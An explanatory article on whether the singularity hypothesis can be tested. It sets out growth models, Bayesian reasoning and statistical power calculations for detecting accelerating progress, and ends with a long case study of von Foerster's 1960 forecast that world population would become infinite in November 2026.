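# Has the singularity hypothesis had enough time to be tested, and what would count as evidence?

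## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what would count as evidence

The singularity hypothesis is that technological progress speeds up further progress enough to keep its rate rising, until growth is unlike any in the past. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before.

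Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have since attached the word to different ideas. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, from accelerating change to progress that becomes infinite (which, he notes, few people, if any, find plausible). Four versions matter most for testing, and some could be true even if others are false.

### Four claims that share a name

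The best-known mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected that once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

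In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) quotes Good's argument at length and uses it to describe a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events. This is a claim about the limits of human foresight, and no growth statistic tests it directly. Vinge also thought that superhuman minds were essential to the singularity. Without them, he wrote, fast progress would only leave people with more technical riches than they could absorb.

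The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a much broader claim, the "law of accelerating returns", which he applies to biological evolution as well as to technology. In Sandberg's summary, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods that build the next, so progress speeds up. Success also draws in more resources, which makes the growth rate increase. When one method reaches its limit, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another replaces it. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil thought the data might justify a growth rate that itself rises exponentially, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster. His claim does not require anything to become infinite.

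Economists who study explosive growth define it as yearly growth of the whole economy far above anything on record; William Nordhaus sets the line at 20% a year. Such growth could happen whether or not anyone can foresee what follows. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines at first complement skilled workers and later, as their price falls, replace them. Factories can produce such machines to meet demand, whereas new human workers take years to grow up. In the model, growth becomes at least ten times faster than today's, and the economy doubles in months.

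The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the intelligence explosion claim is false. But in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes it from the economists' weaker claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that every account of the singularity includes acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence, which he said the earlier definition had taken for granted. He wrote that the superintelligent minds may be machines or humans whose abilities technology has amplified.

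Acceleration is the only one of the three features that anyone can measure well in advance, so most tests look for it. These tests therefore cover only part of the hypothesis. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but denies that the change would be a special break, because on a cosmic scale it would be one more step in a long series. Clear evidence of acceleration would not settle his disagreement with Kurzweil.

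### The growth equation

Most models of self-feeding progress start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, or of AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback, so when A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r.

Suppose A starts at 1 and takes ten years to reach 2. Going from 2 to 4 is twice the distance at 2^r times the speed, so the second doubling takes 2/2^r times as long as the first. Each later doubling differs from the one before it by the same ratio. The table shows how many years after the start A reaches each level.

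| Level of A | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 44.1 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 72.4 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 748 | 100 | 19.98 |

With r at 0.5, technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. With r at 1, every doubling takes ten years, which is exponential growth. With r at 2, the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. In the model, A passes every finite level before year 20. Year 20 is the finite-time singularity, and the growth leading to it is hyperbolic.

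Nothing here depends on choosing r = 2. Whenever r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and such a series always has a finite sum. At r = 1.1 the sum is about 149 years. (Economists who model self-improving AI also write r for a different quantity, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The two numbers generally differ, but both have their threshold at 1.)

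Thorstad gives figures that show how much faster hyperbolic growth is than exponential growth. Machine intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

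Growth can be super-exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and still never reach a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, but so slowly that A stays finite at every date. The same paper also considers the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If each new AI system needs at least three months of training and testing, for example, there can be at most four generations in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. A measured rise in the growth rate would be evidence for super-exponential growth, but it would not show whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

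Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects A to become infinite in reality. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, they expect the model to stop matching the world before the singular date, perhaps because A approaches an upper limit and the curve bends into an S. Sandberg compares this to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but don't discredit it elsewhere.

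This seems reasonable, but it changes what a failed prediction means. If the predicted date passes and nothing has become infinite, that doesn't refute the modeller, who never expected the curve to hold all the way to infinity. The fair test is whether a hyperbola fits a substantial stretch of the record better than an equally simple curve such as an exponential. Defenders could abuse this test by always saying that growth reached its limit early, so Thorstad insists on sustained growth. Many quantities accelerate for a while and then flatten, but an intelligence explosion requires acceleration to last while intelligence grows by orders of magnitude.

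### What makes an observation evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Good reasoned in this Bayesian way. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because someone who starts with a probability of zero can never learn from data.

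Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion has a low prior probability, so claims of one need strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then considers two pieces of evidence.

Both believers and sceptics would expect the long record of fast but steady progress in computing. The early part of an accelerating curve looks much like an exponential, and an industry that keeps adding money and engineers can hold a steady pace for decades. If the record has a probability of 95% on the believer's view and 90% on the sceptic's, the ratio is 1.06, and the 1% belief barely changes. The two sides don't disagree about the speed of computing progress, so it doesn't settle the question, though people often cite it as if it did.

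Suppose that the doubling time of AI capability shrinks several times in a row, while the number of human researchers and their computing power stay about the same. Feedback with r above 1 would produce this pattern. Without such feedback, it would take a lucky run of breakthroughs or a fault in the measure. If the pattern has a 60% probability with the feedback and a 3% probability without it, the ratio is 20, and a belief of 1% rises to about 17%. The ratio is this high mainly because the inputs stay constant. If spending on AI had tripled over the same years, the money could explain the acceleration, and the ratio would fall back towards 1.

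Some popular evidence is weak by this standard. For example, people often list the great turning points of evolution and history and show that the gaps between them shrink. Sandberg warns that such lists are prone to bias and easy to cherry-pick, because people remember more about recent times and recent events look more dramatic. A list would probably show shrinking gaps whether or not progress was accelerating. Theodore Modis, a physicist and critic of the hypothesis, fitted an S-curve to a set of turning points, and Kurzweil then drew an accelerating curve from the same set.

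An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers has a related weakness. He supports the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, a stage at which sceptics also expect rapid gains.

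Evidence against the hypothesis also counts for more if somebody named it beforehand. In 1993, Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. He also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and the faster spread of new ideas. These are weaker evidence than the hardware test because ordinary technical progress also causes them.

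Measures also differ in how early they should respond. Leading indicators, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out and the speed at which their capabilities improve, should move before economic growth does. Lagging indicators move only after a new technology has spread through the economy and firms have reorganised their work around it. They include growth in gross domestic product and growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

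If AI began to speed up its own development this year, economic growth might still look normal in next year's national accounts. That would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because normal growth so soon would be almost as probable if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. Normal growth twenty years later would be strong evidence against it.

Leading indicators can provide evidence earlier, but only on a narrower question, since faster AI progress might not spread to the rest of the economy, or even continue. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

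### A law of history or a conditional claim

Kurzweil's version of the hypothesis is a general law, so we can test it against the historical record. Eden and colleagues set out the usual "Argument from Acceleration" for it: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades; if it does, it will transform bodies, minds and societies; so the transformation is likely. Critics mostly attack the expectation that acceleration will continue. Modis, for one, holds that progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. Long records of output, population and technology already provide evidence on this dispute, so testing it doesn't require waiting for a particular machine to be built.

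Good's version predicts that progress will accelerate once AI can do AI research, so the time available for testing it begins only then. A century of steady or falling growth before that point is compatible with the prediction. Past acceleration doesn't confirm it either, because something else must have caused that acceleration. For this reason, Sandberg thinks historical trend data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion.

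A conditional claim is hard to test because its defenders can always say that the condition has not yet been met. Eden (2010) asked a conference in Munich whether anyone can refute or corroborate the hypothesis, and if so, how. For Good's version, an answer has to specify in advance how much of the research AI must do, how much faster progress should then become, and within how many years.

The condition can be met by degrees. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that AI systems have already found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped write the code of their successors, while people still did most of the research. If the feedback is real and strong, progress at a given level of human effort and computing power should speed up as AI does a larger share of the research. If AI went from doing a tenth of the research to nearly all of it and progress did not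 speed up, that would be evidence against Good's version long before any economic statistic changed.

A single speed-up would not be enough to confirm the singularity hypothesis. Suppose a new tool makes every AI researcher twice as productive. This doubles k in the growth equation but leaves r unchanged. With r at 1, the doubling time falls from ten years to five and then stays at five, so growth is faster but still exponential. To distinguish a better tool from a self-reinforcing process, an observer has to check whether the doubling time keeps shrinking after the first jump.

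## How long a record is needed to detect accelerating growth

How long that check takes depends on how quickly the growth rate rises and how much it varies for other reasons. Statisticians call this other variation noise. In a national economy it comes from recessions, wars, bad harvests and errors in the national accounts, and it can easily change growth more in a single year than a slow acceleration does in a decade.

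### Why a hyperbola looks ordinary for so long

In the growth equation with r = 2, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. With 50 years left, A grows by 2% a year, which would look like ordinary economic growth. With 20 years left, the rate is 5%. It reaches Nordhaus's 20% threshold for explosive growth only when 5 years remain, so anyone who waits for explosive growth before believing in the hyperbola would have little time left before the singularity.

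An observer could look for the rise in growth directly by comparing two ten-year averages. Suppose that noise typically shifts each year's measured growth by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), independently of other years. Averaging over ten years cancels much of this noise, so the difference between the two averages has a typical error, called its standard error, of about 0.9 points. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors, because noise alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty.

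| Years before the singularity | Average growth per year | Difference from the first decade | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 | 2.2% | – | – |
| 40 to 30 | 2.9% | 0.65 points | 0.7 |
| 30 to 20 | 4.1% | 1.8 points | 2.0 |
| 20 to 10 | 6.9% | 4.7 points | 5.3 |

After twenty years, the observer has seen nothing unusual. After thirty, the observer has about a 50% chance of detecting the acceleration, because the true difference is right at the threshold and noise pushes the measured difference below it about half the time. The acceleration is unmistakable by the fourth decade, but that decade ends only ten years before the singularity.

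Fitting a straight line through all the yearly growth rates and checking whether it slopes upwards works a bit better. The power of this test, the probability that it detects a real acceleration, is only about one in eight after 20 years. It reaches 80% after about 33 years, when A is already growing by 6% a year and 17 years remain. Halving the noise would shorten this only to about 25 years. Most of the delay comes from the shape of the curve, because the growth rate takes 25 years to rise from 2% to 4%.

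For trends that climb steadily there is a handy formula. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, wanted to know how long stations that monitor ozone and ultraviolet light have to run. The number of years of monthly data that gives a 90% chance of detecting a trend is about

n = [3.3 × (σ / ω) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the size of the noise, ω is the trend per year, and φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. With noise of 10%, a trend of 0.5% a year and no correlation, detection takes 16.3 years. With a trend of 0.1% a year, it takes 47.8 years. If φ is 0.5, so that high months tend to follow high months, detecting the 0.5% trend takes 23.4 years, and ignoring the correlation would underestimate the required record by about seven years. Detection takes longer because correlated noise produces long runs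 that look like trends.

The length of the wait is uncertain because researchers have to estimate φ from data. For ozone at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives about 14 years. If the estimate of φ rests on only two years of measurements, Weatherhead and colleagues put the 95% range at 9 to 20 years. They also found that a sudden shift in the level of the data, such as when a station replaces an instrument, can lengthen the wait by half or more. The same problem arises in growth statistics when a statistical office changes its methods, and in measures of AI capability when researchers replace a benchmark.

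### Detecting a sudden jump

Growth might also rise in one step. If the observer knows the earlier average well, the number of years that gives 80% power is about

n = (2.8 × noise / jump)²

The 2.8 is the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors plus 0.84, so that the test detects four out of five real jumps. With noise of 1.5 points, a 1-point jump in growth takes about 18 years to detect, and a 5-point jump takes less than one. Because of the square, halving the jump quadruples the time. A modest effect of AI on growth could therefore go undetected for a generation, although a dramatic rise would show up almost at once.

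The formula assumes that the noise is independent from year to year and that the observer named the date of the jump beforehand, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

Good and bad years tend to come in runs. If the correlation between one year's noise and the next is 0.5, an average over many years carries about a third as much information as it would if the years were independent. The time needed to detect a 1-point jump in growth then rises from 18 years to about 52.

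Choosing the date of the change after looking at the data also lengthens the record needed. An economist who notices on a chart that growth seems to pick up in a certain year, and then tests for a change in that year, has in effect tried every year and kept the best one. The test will often find a change in pure noise. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated how much stricter the threshold has to be. The test statistic is roughly the square of the estimated change measured in standard errors. For a change in one quantity, it must exceed 3.79 if the analyst fixes the date in advance, and 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record for it. In standard errors, the threshold rises from about 1.9 to 2.9, which lengthens the record needed from 18 years to about 32.

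The table gives the approximate wait in years for 80% power, with noise of 1.5 points.

| Jump in growth | Date named beforehand | Date named beforehand, correlation of 0.5 | Date searched for | Date searched for, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 71 | 210 | 129 | 386 |
| 1 point | 18 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 2 points | 4 | 12 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 points | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | 2 |

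The figures for a searched date are too optimistic when the jump is recent. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides on econometrics, recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the record out of the search, because estimates near the ends are misleading. In a growth record that starts in 1950, a search that follows this rule could not include a break in 2023 until about 2036. Special tests for the last few observations compare a model's recent errors with its errors in earlier stretches of the same length, but a few unusual years can't show that a new growth rate will last.

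Even half a century of data may not be enough to tell whether the pattern of growth has changed, or in which decade. Hansen tested for a change in an equation for forecasting US economic growth, using quarterly figures from 1960 to 2011. By the standard calculation, noise alone would produce so large a result only 0.8% of the time, which looks like strong evidence of a change. But when he simulated how the test behaves on this particular sample, the figure rose to 10.6%. His best estimate for the date of the change was late 1980. One method put the 90% range at 1979 to 1982, and another put it at 1981 to 2011.

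### The same dispute about global warming

Climate scientists have faced this problem in the debate over whether global warming has sped up. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) examined four temperature records that run to 2023. In one of them, the fitted warming rate rose by 53%, from 0.019°C a year in 1970–2012 to 0.029°C in 2013–2023. That increase was too small to count as a detection. Because the data were noisy and the date of the change wasn't fixed in advance, the later rate had to be at least 0.039°C a year, about double the earlier one. A model that ignored the correlation in the noise produced several spurious changes after 1970.

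They also calculated that a change starting in 2010 had to be at least 84% to be detectable by 2024. A change of 58% would be enough by 2030, and 39% by 2040.

Removing natural variation from a record can make acceleration detectable without waiting for more data. *Timescales for Detecting a Significant Acceleration in Sea Level Rise* (Haigh, Wahl and colleagues, 2014) concluded that this was the most important step towards early detection in sea-level records. In 2026 Foster and Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration in global warming. They used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed natural variation, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*. The statistician Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 paper, remains less sure that warming has accelerated, as Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*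 reports.

Economists could likewise remove the effects of recessions and pandemics before they look for acceleration. But choosing what to remove after seeing the data would give them back the freedom that the stricter threshold was meant to take away. It is safer to name the date of the suspected acceleration in advance. Beaulieu and colleagues note that a smaller change becomes detectable if the date comes from independent evidence. For an intelligence explosion, this evidence could be a record of how much AI research is done by AI systems.

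### How little an uneventful wait proves

The absence of a singularity so far is weak evidence against the hypothesis, though people sometimes argue that a singularity would have come by now if it were coming at all.

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to a singularity between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely, and 50% to there never being one. The probability of no singularity in the first 26 years is 74% if one is coming this century and 100% if one never comes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.74, which lowers the probability of a singularity from 50% to 0.74/1.74, or about 43%. If there is still no singularity, the probability falls to 33% by 2050 and 20% by 2075, and it doesn't drop below 5% until 2095.

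Meanwhile, this person's probability of a singularity within the next ten years rises slightly, from 5% in 2000 to 5.7% in 2026, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. Accounting for advance signs doesn't change the belief much either, unless they would appear very early. If signs always appeared ten years before a singularity, and none had appeared by 2026, the belief would be 39% instead of 43%.

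Years without the predicted event count much more against a forecast with a narrow range of dates. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If someone gave it a 50% chance of arriving in that period, spread evenly over the 25 years, 21 years without it would cut that chance to 14%. A forecaster who spread the same 50% over a century would put little of it on the first 25 years, and so would deserve little credit if the event didn't happen in them.

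### What no finite record can settle

Longer records would solve most of these problems. But the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that, however long we watch, we can't tell whether growth is heading for a finite-time singularity without making strong assumptions about the curve.

Let f(A) be the speed of progress when technology is at level A. Rising by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time to the singularity:

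t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity if and only if the sum is finite, provided f(A) stays above zero so that growth never stalls. A record covers only the levels that A has already passed, say from 1 to 1,000, and that part of the sum is finite for any curve that reached 1,000. Whether the whole sum is finite therefore depends only on the levels above 1,000, which nobody has observed.

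For example, A could grow at a speed of A² until it reaches 1,000, and at 1,000A after that. A record ending at 1,000 would be perfectly hyperbolic, yet all later growth would be exponential and A would never become infinite. Growth could also be exponential up to 1,000 and hyperbolic afterwards, and the record would contain no sign of the change.

The usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, treats all super-exponential growth as hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. A measured r above 1 suggests that growth was super-exponential during the period measured, but the prediction that it will continue hyperbolically depends on the modeller's choice of equation.

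Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps gaining 10 percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is super-exponential but not hyperbolic, though a reader of the economics-inspired models might conclude that all super-exponential growth is hyperbolic. After a hundred months, A doubles about every two days, but it is still finite on every date because its growth rate rises by only 10 points a month.

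Hyperbolic growth would look different even in these three months. On any hyperbola from the growth equation, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. If the three figures are the growth rates at the start of each month, their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3. A straight line through the first two reaches zero one month later, so a hyperbola that fits the first two figures would be infinite by the start of the third month. The third rate is only 30%, which rules out that hyperbola. Three clean measurements are therefore enough to choose between these two formulas, but not to exclude every other formula with a singularity.

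Measurements of intelligence are very noisy, and growth that leads to a singularity can differ only slightly from growth that doesn't. If the level of intelligence, A, grows at a speed of A log A, there is no singularity, but there is one if the speed is A(log A)^1.1. As A rises from a thousand to a million, the ratio between these two speeds changes by only 7%. Ord thinks it will be extremely hard to predict from data what happens near this boundary.

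The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to the claim that A would literally become infinite, which hardly anyone believes. No finite record can prove that growth will stay exponential, either. Data can still show whether growth was super-exponential over a given period. Ord himself counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as limited evidence against it.

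A claim with a date or a stated threshold can also be proved wrong. If someone predicts that world output will grow by at least 20% in some year before 2050, we can check the prediction once the accounts for 2049 are available, whatever growth does afterwards. An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to be a mathematical singularity to matter. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A jump of that size would be visible very quickly.

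### When the clock starts

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil have each named a date. So have Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who made the 1960 population forecast, and David Roodman, who fitted a growth model to the history of world output. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a waiting time instead.

| Who | Year of the claim | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Twentieth century |
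| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Infinite population | 13 November 2026 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| Roodman | 2020 | Infinite output | About 2047 |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Infinite computing speed | Four years after AI takes over the work of speeding up computers |

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but doesn't test his main claim, which was about what such a machine would do once it existed.

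*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes Solomonoff's toy model, in which computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. The model ignores the rising difficulty of making better chips, but it does give a specific waiting time. The four years begin only when AI takes over the work, so the lack of an explosion by 1995 would not have been evidence against the model.

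Ord describes a less extreme path. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. The growth rate rises as AI takes over the research. Once AI does all of it and the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially at a much faster, constant rate, then eventually levels off. Because the growth rate on this path rises only during the transition, steady growth at a far higher rate afterwards would not be evidence against an intelligence explosion having happened.

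The time needed to detect faster growth depends on how much of the research AI does. As in Aghion's example, the work that AI can't speed up limits the gain. If AI does a share s of the research, research as a whole becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that capability grows by 30% a year with human research alone, that the noise is 5 percentage points, and that faster research raises growth in proportion. If AI does 10% of the research, growth can rise by at most 3.3 points, which would take about 18 years to detect by the formula for a sudden jump. A share of 25% allows a rise of up to 10 points, which would take two years to detect. At 50%, growth could double, and the increase would probably be detectable in the first year's figures.

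These are the shortest possible waits for each share, because AI systems take time to do their work and people take time to check it. The share also has to be measured by the time the work would take without AI, so it could be small in a company where AI writes nearly all the code but everyone still waits for experiments to finish. The useful record therefore effectively starts only when AI does perhaps a quarter of the work, and the analyst still has to allow for any growth in staff and computing power.

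## World population and the forecast that fell due on 13 November 2026

Of the forecasts that give a date for some quantity becoming infinite, only the oldest has reached its date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual number was about 8.3 billion a month before that date, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Population had already dropped below the predicted curve by the mid-1990s, and its growth rate had begun to fall thirty years before that.

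### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The historian MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster's co-authors on the *Science* paper, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, were his students.

They started from the growth rate of a population, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. In most species crowding lowers this rate, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Numbers then level off in an S-curve, as those of fruit flies in a milk bottle do. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hazards, so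 more people should mean a higher growth rate:

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, a is the growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The population gains a × N people a year, so

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 1 + 1/k. Any positive k puts the exponent above 1, so N must become infinite at some date. The three called this date "doomsday" and could use the data only to estimate it.

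They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit had k at 0.990, give or take 0.009, and doomsday at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differ from this curve by about 7%, which is impressive for a curve with only three constants that covers two thousand years. The exponent in the growth equation is 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the r = 2 hyperbola, with a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left until the forecast date.

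The authors were, or pretended to be, very confident. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years, because they were extending the record by only 4%. That figure is correct in years, but on their curve the population doubles only about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and another 14 times between 1960 and the day before doomsday. By then there would be 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

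### The curve and the count

The table compares the formula with current United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Actual population compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

The forecast for 2020 is too high by more than the stated margin of error can explain. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of its range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

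In an article that SciTechDaily republished as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern wrote that the predictions looked remarkably accurate until around 1993, when population began to fall behind them. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The two accounts differ little. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, within about 1% of the UN estimate, so small differences in the data can shift by a year or so the date when population fell below the forecast.

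"Remarkably accurate" is a bit generous, though. In 1975 the curve was too low by almost twice its usual error of 7%.

The growth rate began to fall much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that world population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The curve required only about 1.5% at that point. After that, the actual rate tended downwards while the curve's rate kept rising. The dates when population passed each billion show that the two rates crossed.

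| Period | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth per year on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 billion | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–2022 | 5 to 8 billion | 1.4% | 6.1% |

The world's population fell below the curve about thirty years after its growth rate peaked. The delay was so long because the size of a population reflects all its past growth. In 1960 the world already had more people than the formula predicted, and the population grew faster than the curve until about 1975, which widened the gap. It then grew more slowly than the curve, but took almost another twenty years to fall below it.

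### Why the growth rate turned

Population growth sped up in the modern era mostly because death rates fell, rather than because people had more children. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive.

This kind of acceleration has a limit. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people, so that it grows by 0.2%. If deaths fall to 15, growth rises to 2.5%, more than twelve times as fast, though the birth rate hasn't changed. But even if nobody died, growth could not exceed 4% unless the birth rate rose. The curve passes 4% in early 2002 and keeps rising.

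Growth began to slow long before it reached any such limit, because birth rates fell too. Demographers call this sequence, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, the demographic transition. Once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Contraception, education and paid work for women, and the move from farms to cities also lowered birth rates. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

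Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, adds that surveys almost everywhere find people want about two children. The 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population. People evidently already had one, Ediev says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

The transition also explains why the earlier fit was good. Falling death rates made population growth accelerate for a long time, and von Foerster's most reliable data came from that period. Ediev dates the close match from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, at a slow 0.03% or so a year, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on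 a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. On this account, growth was not hyperbolic for most of the two thousand years covered by the 1960 paper, even though the paper's curve passed near the old estimates.

### Critics who were right about the wrong thing

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. *Science* printed letters calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One exchange, Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961), runs to eleven pages, including the authors' reply. The authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusion.

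Some critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. This proves that the curve must fail before doomsday, but the curve's doubling time doesn't drop to nine months until May 2025, at a population of about 120 billion. The objection alone therefore gave no reason to doubt the curve's forecast for 1990, or even for 2020.

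The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". If he meant its population figures, he was badly wrong, because the curve kept pace with world population for another three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026 and found that it consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his assessment.

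Still, Dorn's scepticism was sound, and the growth rate peaked a year after he wrote. Spears says population experts at the time knew there was no reason to expect such fast growth to continue. They understood the mechanism that would end the acceleration, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of a physicist who had left it out.

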